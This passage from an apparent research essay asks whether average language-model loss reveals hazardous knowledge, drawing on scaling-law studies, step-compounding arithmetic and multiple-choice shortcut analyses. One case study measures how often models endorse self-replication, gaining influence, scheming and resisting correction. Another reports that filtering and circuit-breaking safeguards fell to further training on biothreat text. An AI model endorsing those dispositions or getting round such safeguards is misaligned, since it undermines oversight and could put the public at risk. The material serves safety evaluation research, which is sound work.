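| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 5.33 |

The average losses are equal, but the model trained on educational pages is better at science and worse at everyday tasks. A slightly smaller pair, with 365 million parameters each, shows the same pattern. Both have an average loss of 3.67, but loss on ARC-Easy is 5.78 for the FineWeb-Edu model and 6.33 for the C4 model. Going from the smaller C4 model to the larger one lowered ARC-Easy loss by 0.08 nats, while training the larger model on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 lowered it by 0.52.

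The MMLU gap is much larger but is probably weaker evidence about knowledge. In the usual version of the test, the answer is a letter from A to D, and a model that split its probability evenly among the four letters would have a loss of 1.39 nats. Both models had a higher loss than that. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this version, the gap mainly reflects how much total probability each model gave to the four letters.

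Architecture also made more difference on some tests than the areas between the curves suggest. After training on FineWeb-Edu, a 421-million-parameter model with the Mamba architecture, which doesn't use attention, had a loss of 5.27 on ARC-Easy. This was 0.46 nats lower than the corresponding Llama model's loss, even though Mamba's average loss on the five text collections was slightly higher, at 3.63. When the models were trained on either of the other two collections, Llama's loss on ARC-Easy was lower by about 0.1 nats. Averaging over several tests can therefore hide differences in one subject, even between models trained on the same text.

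Liu suggests in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the shape of a model might matter too, and that at the same loss a wider model may be better at tasks that need knowledge and a deeper one at tasks that need reasoning. He offers no measurements for this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied width and depth in their small models and saw no shift in the curves, though they weren't looking for this trade-off.

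### A different test or evaluation text

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed Gadre and colleagues' results on 46 tasks to check how often test scores change predictably with average loss. On 18 tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

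This result conflicts less with the one from Du and colleagues than it first appears. Lourie and colleagues asked whether results from small models can forecast the scores of large ones. A sudden jump in scores defeats such a forecast, but two models with the same loss could still have the same score, both before and after the jump. A jump is still a problem for hazardous knowledge, because scores from early copies of a model would suggest no relation with average loss until the knowledge appeared.

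The choice of evaluation text can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better on HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, switching the evaluation text reversed which training collection looked better.

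Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks used by both Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues, measuring loss on C4 for both studies. Three tasks showed different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and improved steadily in the other, perhaps because one used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson and colleagues' results showed no trend because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. An overseer comparing several leading models with similar average losses could miss a trend for the same reason, even if it is real over a wider range.

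### Relative scaling laws

Even in a family with fixed training text, loss on some subjects may fall faster than on others. Held and colleagues measure this with relative scaling laws, which describe how the ratio of two groups' errors changes with compute. They start from the usual assumption that error on a group of text falls as a power of training compute C:

error = α × C^−β

Dividing the error on the group of interest by the error on a baseline group gives

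ratio of errors = γ × C^Δβ

where γ is the first group's α divided by the baseline's α, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the first group's β. If the first group starts with the higher error, a negative Δβ means that the gap narrows with compute and a positive one means that it widens. At zero, the ratio stays constant, and the error on one group predicts the error on the other at any scale.

Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three training collections, 255 in total. Common Pile contains only permissively licensed text, DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC adds machine-written rephrasings to web text. Compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. At each compute budget, they tried several model sizes, training the smaller models on more text, and used the best combination to fit the laws.

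#### Knowledge in academic subjects

The first case study divided the MMLU questions into four groups and used STEM as the baseline. The table shows how far the other groups trailed STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other, including health and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29%, then under 5% | 16%, then under 5% | 19%, then under 5% |
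| DCLM Baseline | 21%, then 12% | 8%, then 2% | 4%, then level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21%, then 4% | 9%, then level | 8%, then level |

With Nemotron-CC, a hundredfold increase in compute reduced STEM loss from 2.45 to 1.56 and humanities loss from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities to STEM loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, which gives a Δβ of about −0.048, or a reduction of about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. If this continued, the two losses would be equal after roughly another doubling of compute, and humanities loss would then keep falling relative to STEM loss indefinitely. That is implausible, so the formula is best treated as a description of the measured range. Held and colleagues likewise call such laws empirical diagnostics.

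This case partly supports the objection. More compute improved performance in every broad field, so a model with lower overall loss also performed better in all of them. But the fields improved at different rates, and the humanities gap at the largest budget was three times as large with DCLM Baseline as with Nemotron-CC.

Held and colleagues also forecast MMLU accuracy, but they used loss on the MMLU answers rather than on general text. They fitted one curve to predict MMLU loss from compute and a second, S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from MMLU loss. The second curve also worked for models from other developers that they had left out of the fit. Success with this targeted loss is no evidence that average loss on general text would predict accuracy as well.

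The forecast depended on the format of the questions. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when the loss covered only the answer's letter, but 61% when it also covered the answer's text, and with the text included the loss fell smoothly. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may therefore depend partly on how they posed the questions. A model whose score on a hazardous subject stays at chance may still be learning about it.

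#### Regional varieties of English

The second case study used written texts from the International Corpus of English, with American English as the baseline. Loss fell for every variety. For each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English, widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lankan English and 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English, and hardly changed for Singaporean English.

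Models improved faster, relative to American English, on varieties of English with more speakers online. Across ten varieties, the correlation between the number of speakers and the rate of improvement was 0.82 to 0.84, though the number of speakers is only a rough proxy for the amount of training text. If the same pattern holds for technical subjects, knowledge of a rare hazardous subject may improve more slowly than average loss suggests.

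Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. The gaps between varieties changed with model size when the amount of text was fixed, but stayed almost the same when a model with 40 million parameters was trained on more text. This suggests that average loss may be a more consistent guide when following one model through training than when comparing models of different sizes, although a result from such a small model may not hold for large ones.

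#### Answers about risky behaviour

The third case study, on AI risk, tested which behaviour a model would endorse, not whether it had hazardous knowledge. It used 154 sets of questions by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic about behaviour such as improving or copying itself, gaining influence, scheming or resisting correction. Held and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answers.

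Answers favouring self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with compute. The likelihood of answers favouring scheming changed by at most 0.06 percentage points per tenfold increase. For resistance to correction, it was also nearly flat with Common Pile but fell by 0.29 points with DCLM Baseline and 0.39 with Nemotron-CC. All the averages stayed between about 49% and 53%, close to the 50% that would indicate no preference.

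These results can't show whether average loss predicts hazardous knowledge. A model could endorse copying itself but be unable to explain how to do it, or answer detailed questions about pathogens correctly but reject every risky statement.

The method could help answer that question, since Held and colleagues released all 255 models. A researcher could use the correct answers to WMDP biology questions as one group and general text as the baseline. A roughly constant ratio would support the objection, while a growing one would mean that hazardous knowledge lags behind the average. Even the largest of these models used less than a hundredth of the compute O'Brien and colleagues used for each of theirs, so the trend might not hold for models large enough to matter.

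### Two worked comparisons

In the first hypothetical case, a developer trains four models of different sizes on the same text, then tests each one on four-option multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject. One in every million tokens in the evaluation text is decisive.

| Model | Average loss | Mean loss on decisive tokens | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2.40 | 6.0 | 25% |
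| Second | 2.20 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Third | 2.00 | 3.9 | 40% |
| Largest | 1.80 | 2.6 | 54% |

The developer then trains a fifth model on the same text and measures an average loss of 1.90. This is halfway between the losses of the third and largest models, so the natural forecast is a score of 47%. The forecast is useful even though decisive tokens account for only 0.0000013 of the 0.2 nats separating those two models, or about one part in 150,000. A chance variation of 0.00267 nats in the average would move the forecast by about 0.2 percentage points.

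In the second case, two models have the same size and are trained on the same number of tokens, but model A's training text includes many biology papers and model B's includes fiction instead. The developer evaluates both on a mixture of web pages, biology papers and fiction.

| Part of the evaluation text | Share of tokens | Loss for model A | Loss for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 98% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
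| Biology papers | 1% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Fiction | 1% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Average | 100% | 1.912 | 1.912 |

Suppose the decisive tokens are in the biology papers, and model A gives them a typical probability of 50% while model B gives them 1%. The forecast from the first case would be 46% for both models, but model A might answer 60% of the questions correctly and model B 30%. If model B's loss on web pages were also 0.01 nats lower, it would have the lower average loss and seem more knowledgeable than model A.

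### Where dilution defeats the comparison

Because hazard-relevant tokens are diluted in general text, a difference in average loss on that text can't directly show a difference in hazardous knowledge. This is especially true of models from different developers, who rarely train on the same text. A change in training text breaks the link between average loss and hazardous knowledge, and because of dilution, the break can't be detected from the average.

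Average loss can still indirectly predict hazardous knowledge within one training run, or within a family of models trained on the same mixture. The developer must first test some of the models on the subject and confirm that the scores follow average loss. The developer can then use loss to estimate scores for models between the tested ones, but not as a replacement for testing. The developer would have to test again whenever the mixture changed, for example in a later phase of training on more specialised text.

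A very large difference in average loss can also be informative even if the models weren't trained on exactly the same text. A general-purpose model that predicts ordinary text far worse than any model known to pass a hazardous-knowledge test probably can't pass that test. This wouldn't hold for a small specialist model trained mainly on biology papers, which could have a high loss on web pages and still answer biology questions well.

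## From lower token loss to a usable capability

A developer who measures loss on decisive tokens, rather than inferring knowledge from average loss, still has to work out how a fall in that loss affects what the model can do. Even a small fall can matter a great deal, because success at a task may require every decisive step to be right.

### Ten steps that must all be right

Suppose the instructions for developing black-and-white film have ten steps, each with one decisive token, such as a temperature, a time or the name of the next chemical bath. One wrong token ruins the film. If a model gets each decisive token right independently with probability p, it gets all ten right with probability p^10.

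| Probability of getting a step right | Loss on each decisive token, in nats | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model must get one decisive token right at each step. Raising its probability of choosing each decisive token correctly from 60% to 95% makes it about 100 times as likely to complete the task, but lowers the loss on each of those tokens by only 0.46 nats. If one token in a million is decisive, the average loss falls by 0.00000046 nats.

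Probabilities multiply while losses add up, so

probability of getting all ten right = exp(−total loss on the ten decisive tokens)

Success depends on this total, which falls from 5.1 to 0.5 nats, and not on the average.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of s. The number is about ln s / ln p, where p is the model's accuracy on each step. For a success rate of 50%, that is 0.69 divided by the loss per step, so halving the loss doubles the number of steps. At that rate, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693, although their losses differ by only 0.009 nats per step.

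Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares this with chip manufacturing, where a chip has to survive hundreds or thousands of steps. Over 1,000 steps, 99.9% reliability per step gives a yield of 36.8%, and 99.99% gives about 90%.

### When the steps are not independent

Each token's loss is calculated given the correct earlier text, so multiplying the probabilities is exact for a single set of instructions. Multiplying assumes the steps are independent when the 60% is an average over many sets of instructions or comes from testing the steps separately.

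Suppose a model gets every step right in half of all ten-step procedures and gets each step of the others right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60% per step, but it completes about 50% of the procedures, rather than the 0.6% expected if every step had an independent 60% chance of being right.

Steps can also be harder in sequence than alone. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason over longer chains, tested a model on school maths problems joined into chains. The model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two and 56.75% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that had to insert items into a data structure repeatedly. Training on single insertions improved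 performance on the chains only marginally.

Sinha and colleagues found that such drops occur partly because mistakes earlier in a conversation make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the experimenters inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more mistakes at turn 100.

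Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering didn't have this problem. Reasoning also let models do much longer calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that had to answer directly failed when given more than six. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how people run it, which its loss on a fixed text doesn't capture.

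### When the model can correct mistakes

Some mistakes are reversible. Someone developing film can check a bath with a thermometer before pouring it in. If a check catches a wrong step with probability c and allows one more try, the probability of getting the step right becomes

p + (1 − p) × c × p

With p = 60% and c = 50%, the success rate per step is 72%, and the probability of completing all ten steps rises from 0.6% to 3.7%. A check that catches every mistake raises that probability to 17%. With p = 95%, the same two checks raise it from 60% to 77% and 98%, respectively.

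Repeating the whole procedure can help too. With a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 45% chance of at least one success, though someone has to recognise which attempt worked. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that repetition helps with slips, which vary between attempts, but not with missing knowledge. A model that has learned the wrong developing time will probably give it again.

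They also argue that errors don't build up evenly over a long answer. If k of its n tokens are decisive,

probability of a correct answer ≈ (1 − error rate on decisive tokens)^k × (1 − error rate on the rest)^(n−k)

Suppose a 500-token answer contains the ten film steps, and the error rate is 5% on each of those steps and 0.01% on every other token. The whole answer is correct 57% of the time. Adding 500 tokens of easy explanation lowers that only to 54%, whereas it would fall to about 33% if the error rate were uniform across tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues base the formula on other researchers' results and have not measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

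*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It measured the length of a task by how long a person takes to do it. It found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than earlier ones, which tended to repeat failed actions.

Ord (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025) showed that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Under that rule, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

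*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao reports that Ord has since concluded that it does fall. Suppose an agent has a constant success rate of 90% per hour on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, rather than the 25% expected if every task had the same 50% hourly success rate. The agent seems to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

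Zhao proposes running each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 41% in this example. For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, both runs succeeded more often than this predicts. Under Zhao's assumptions, this counts against a constant or falling rate. The result for a later release depends on how METR obtained the human times, so the question remains open.

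### A right answer in different words

A fall in loss can understate a gain in capability, and the level of loss can also overstate or understate what a model can do. One reason is that loss depends on wording. The health leaflet says beriberi comes from a lack of "thiamine", but "vitamin B1" would be equally correct. Here are invented probabilities for two models.

| Model | "thiamine" | "vitamin B1" | Wrong answers | Loss on "thiamine", in nats |
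|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.80 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.51 |

Model A has the higher loss, although it is right 90% of the time and model B only 60%. If model A learned that health leaflets tend to use the word "thiamine", its loss could fall to 0.11 nats without any gain in medical knowledge.

These differences also compound. If each step of a ten-step procedure had two acceptable wordings and a model gave each of them 45%, it would reproduce a particular text only 0.03% of the time but get the procedure right 35% of the time. The exponential of minus the total loss is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer, and equals it only if exactly one wording is acceptable. A developer could add up the probabilities of all acceptable wordings, but would need a list of them, and a complex task may also have several correct plans.

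### Predictions with the correct text supplied

Per-token loss is measured after the correct preceding text, even if the model would have written something else. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formally distinguishes training, where each prediction follows a correct beginning, from use, where the model continues from its own output.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which the first step is much harder than the rest. Several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between points and has to write out the path to a given goal. To choose the first point after the centre, it has to look ahead to find out which path ends at the goal. After that, it only has to look up the next connection in the list.

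During training, the correct earlier points were always in the text, so models learned the easy look-ups and never learned to choose the first point. They picked a path at random even after 200,000 training examples. Models trained to write the path backwards from the goal did much better, because that order requires no looking ahead.

With five paths of four points each, a model that guesses the first point has a loss of 1.61 nats on that point and almost none on the other three, so its average loss over the answer is 0.40 nats. It gets 80% of points right when given the earlier ones, but only 20% of its complete answers are correct. If each path had 20 points, the average loss would fall to 0.08 nats, and still only 20% of complete answers would be correct. The later points dilute the loss within a single answer, which measuring loss on the first point alone would avoid.

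Model editing changes a model's weights to insert a fact without retraining the model. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares results when the test supplies the correct answer tokens with results when the model generates the answer itself. Editing succeeds about 96% of the time in the usual tests, which supply the correct tokens one by one. In realistic question answering, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on a new set of questions. Supplied tokens explain only part of the gap, because the usual tests also cut answers off at the correct length, give credit for partly correct answers and omit the instructions that normally precede a question.

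The same study shows that rewording a question can greatly reduce success. For example, it rephrased "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to ask who her spouse was. With answer tokens supplied in both cases, average success on the CounterFact set fell from 96.5% with the original wording to 40.5% with different wording. On the other two sets, it fell from 95.6% to 79.2% and 77.9%.

An inserted fact is probably more fragile than one a model has read in hundreds of documents, but a rare hazardous fact may appear in only a few, perhaps in similar words. In that case, low loss on one sentence is weak evidence that the model could retrieve the fact when a question is worded differently.

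### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

Asking the model questions avoids some of these problems but introduces others. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, where blind guessing scores 25%. They also found that three language models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% when given the answer choices without the questions.

All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 to make a stricter 868-question test, and compared their models on both groups.

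| Model | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 stricter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strict filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Milder filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 52.79% means it knows 37% of the answers, and a score of 43.20% means it knows 24%. This correction is rough because some of the removed questions may have been easy for models with real knowledge. A model can also recognise a correct choice as a true statement without seeing the question.

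The filtered models still scored above chance (25%) on the stricter questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, leaving out any that make sense only when the choices are shown. The model sees only the question, and the test compares its length-adjusted loss on each of the four possible answers. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance.

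Comparing the correct answer with wrong ones reduces the effect of a model's general familiarity with scientific prose, though unusual wording in one answer can still influence the result.

Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised scores on the stricter questions by only about two percentage points, for both the unfiltered model and the one with the milder filter. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests therefore doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

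### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can also use facts it never learned in training if the prompt supplies them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well.

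High loss on a subject therefore doesn't rule out capability when a model has documents or a search tool. The filtered model in the beriberi example might give "thiamine" a probability of 0.2% on its own and 90% after reading a page about the disease. Its loss on that word would fall from 6.2 to 0.1 nats with no change to its weights. A developer could measure loss on decisive tokens with and without a reference document, to separate what the model remembers from what it can use when given the text.

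The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that the models could find an answer in a short text, not that they could carry out a long procedure from a manual. Sinha and colleagues' models were given every number they needed and still failed to keep a correct total.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model would probably provide little extra help with information a search tool can find, because a person could use the tool directly. This argument is most convincing for a fact that a single search turns up. A model might still help by combining many documents or explaining them to a beginner.

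They also tested circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Adding it to filtering made the models much less able to answer from the abstract. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that both trained the models further on biothreat-related text and gave them the abstract.

### What four kinds of measurement can establish

| Measurement | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
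|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Whether a model predicts a body of text better overall; after calibration, roughly how much it knows compared with related models | Whether it has learned a particular rare subject |
| Loss on decisive tokens | Whether it is getting better at predicting chosen facts in given passages, even gradually | Whether it can retrieve those facts from a differently worded question, or act on them without the correct text before it |
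| Question answering | Whether it can select or produce correct answers under stated conditions | Whether it can combine them into a working procedure, or, without controls for shortcuts, whether it knows the subject |
| Practical task tests | Whether it can complete the tested tasks with the tools, documents and time provided | Whether it would still fail with better tools, more attempts or different instructions |

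Practical tests give the most direct evidence of capability, but they can miss early progress. In the film example, a model that gets 60% of steps right would have an 89% chance of failing all 20 complete attempts. The developer would need about 490 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Loss on the decisive tokens would already have fallen from 0.69 to 0.51 nats as the model's success rate per step rose from 50% to 60%. With 20 attempts, the practical test would not have a 90% chance of showing at least one success until that rate reached about 80%.
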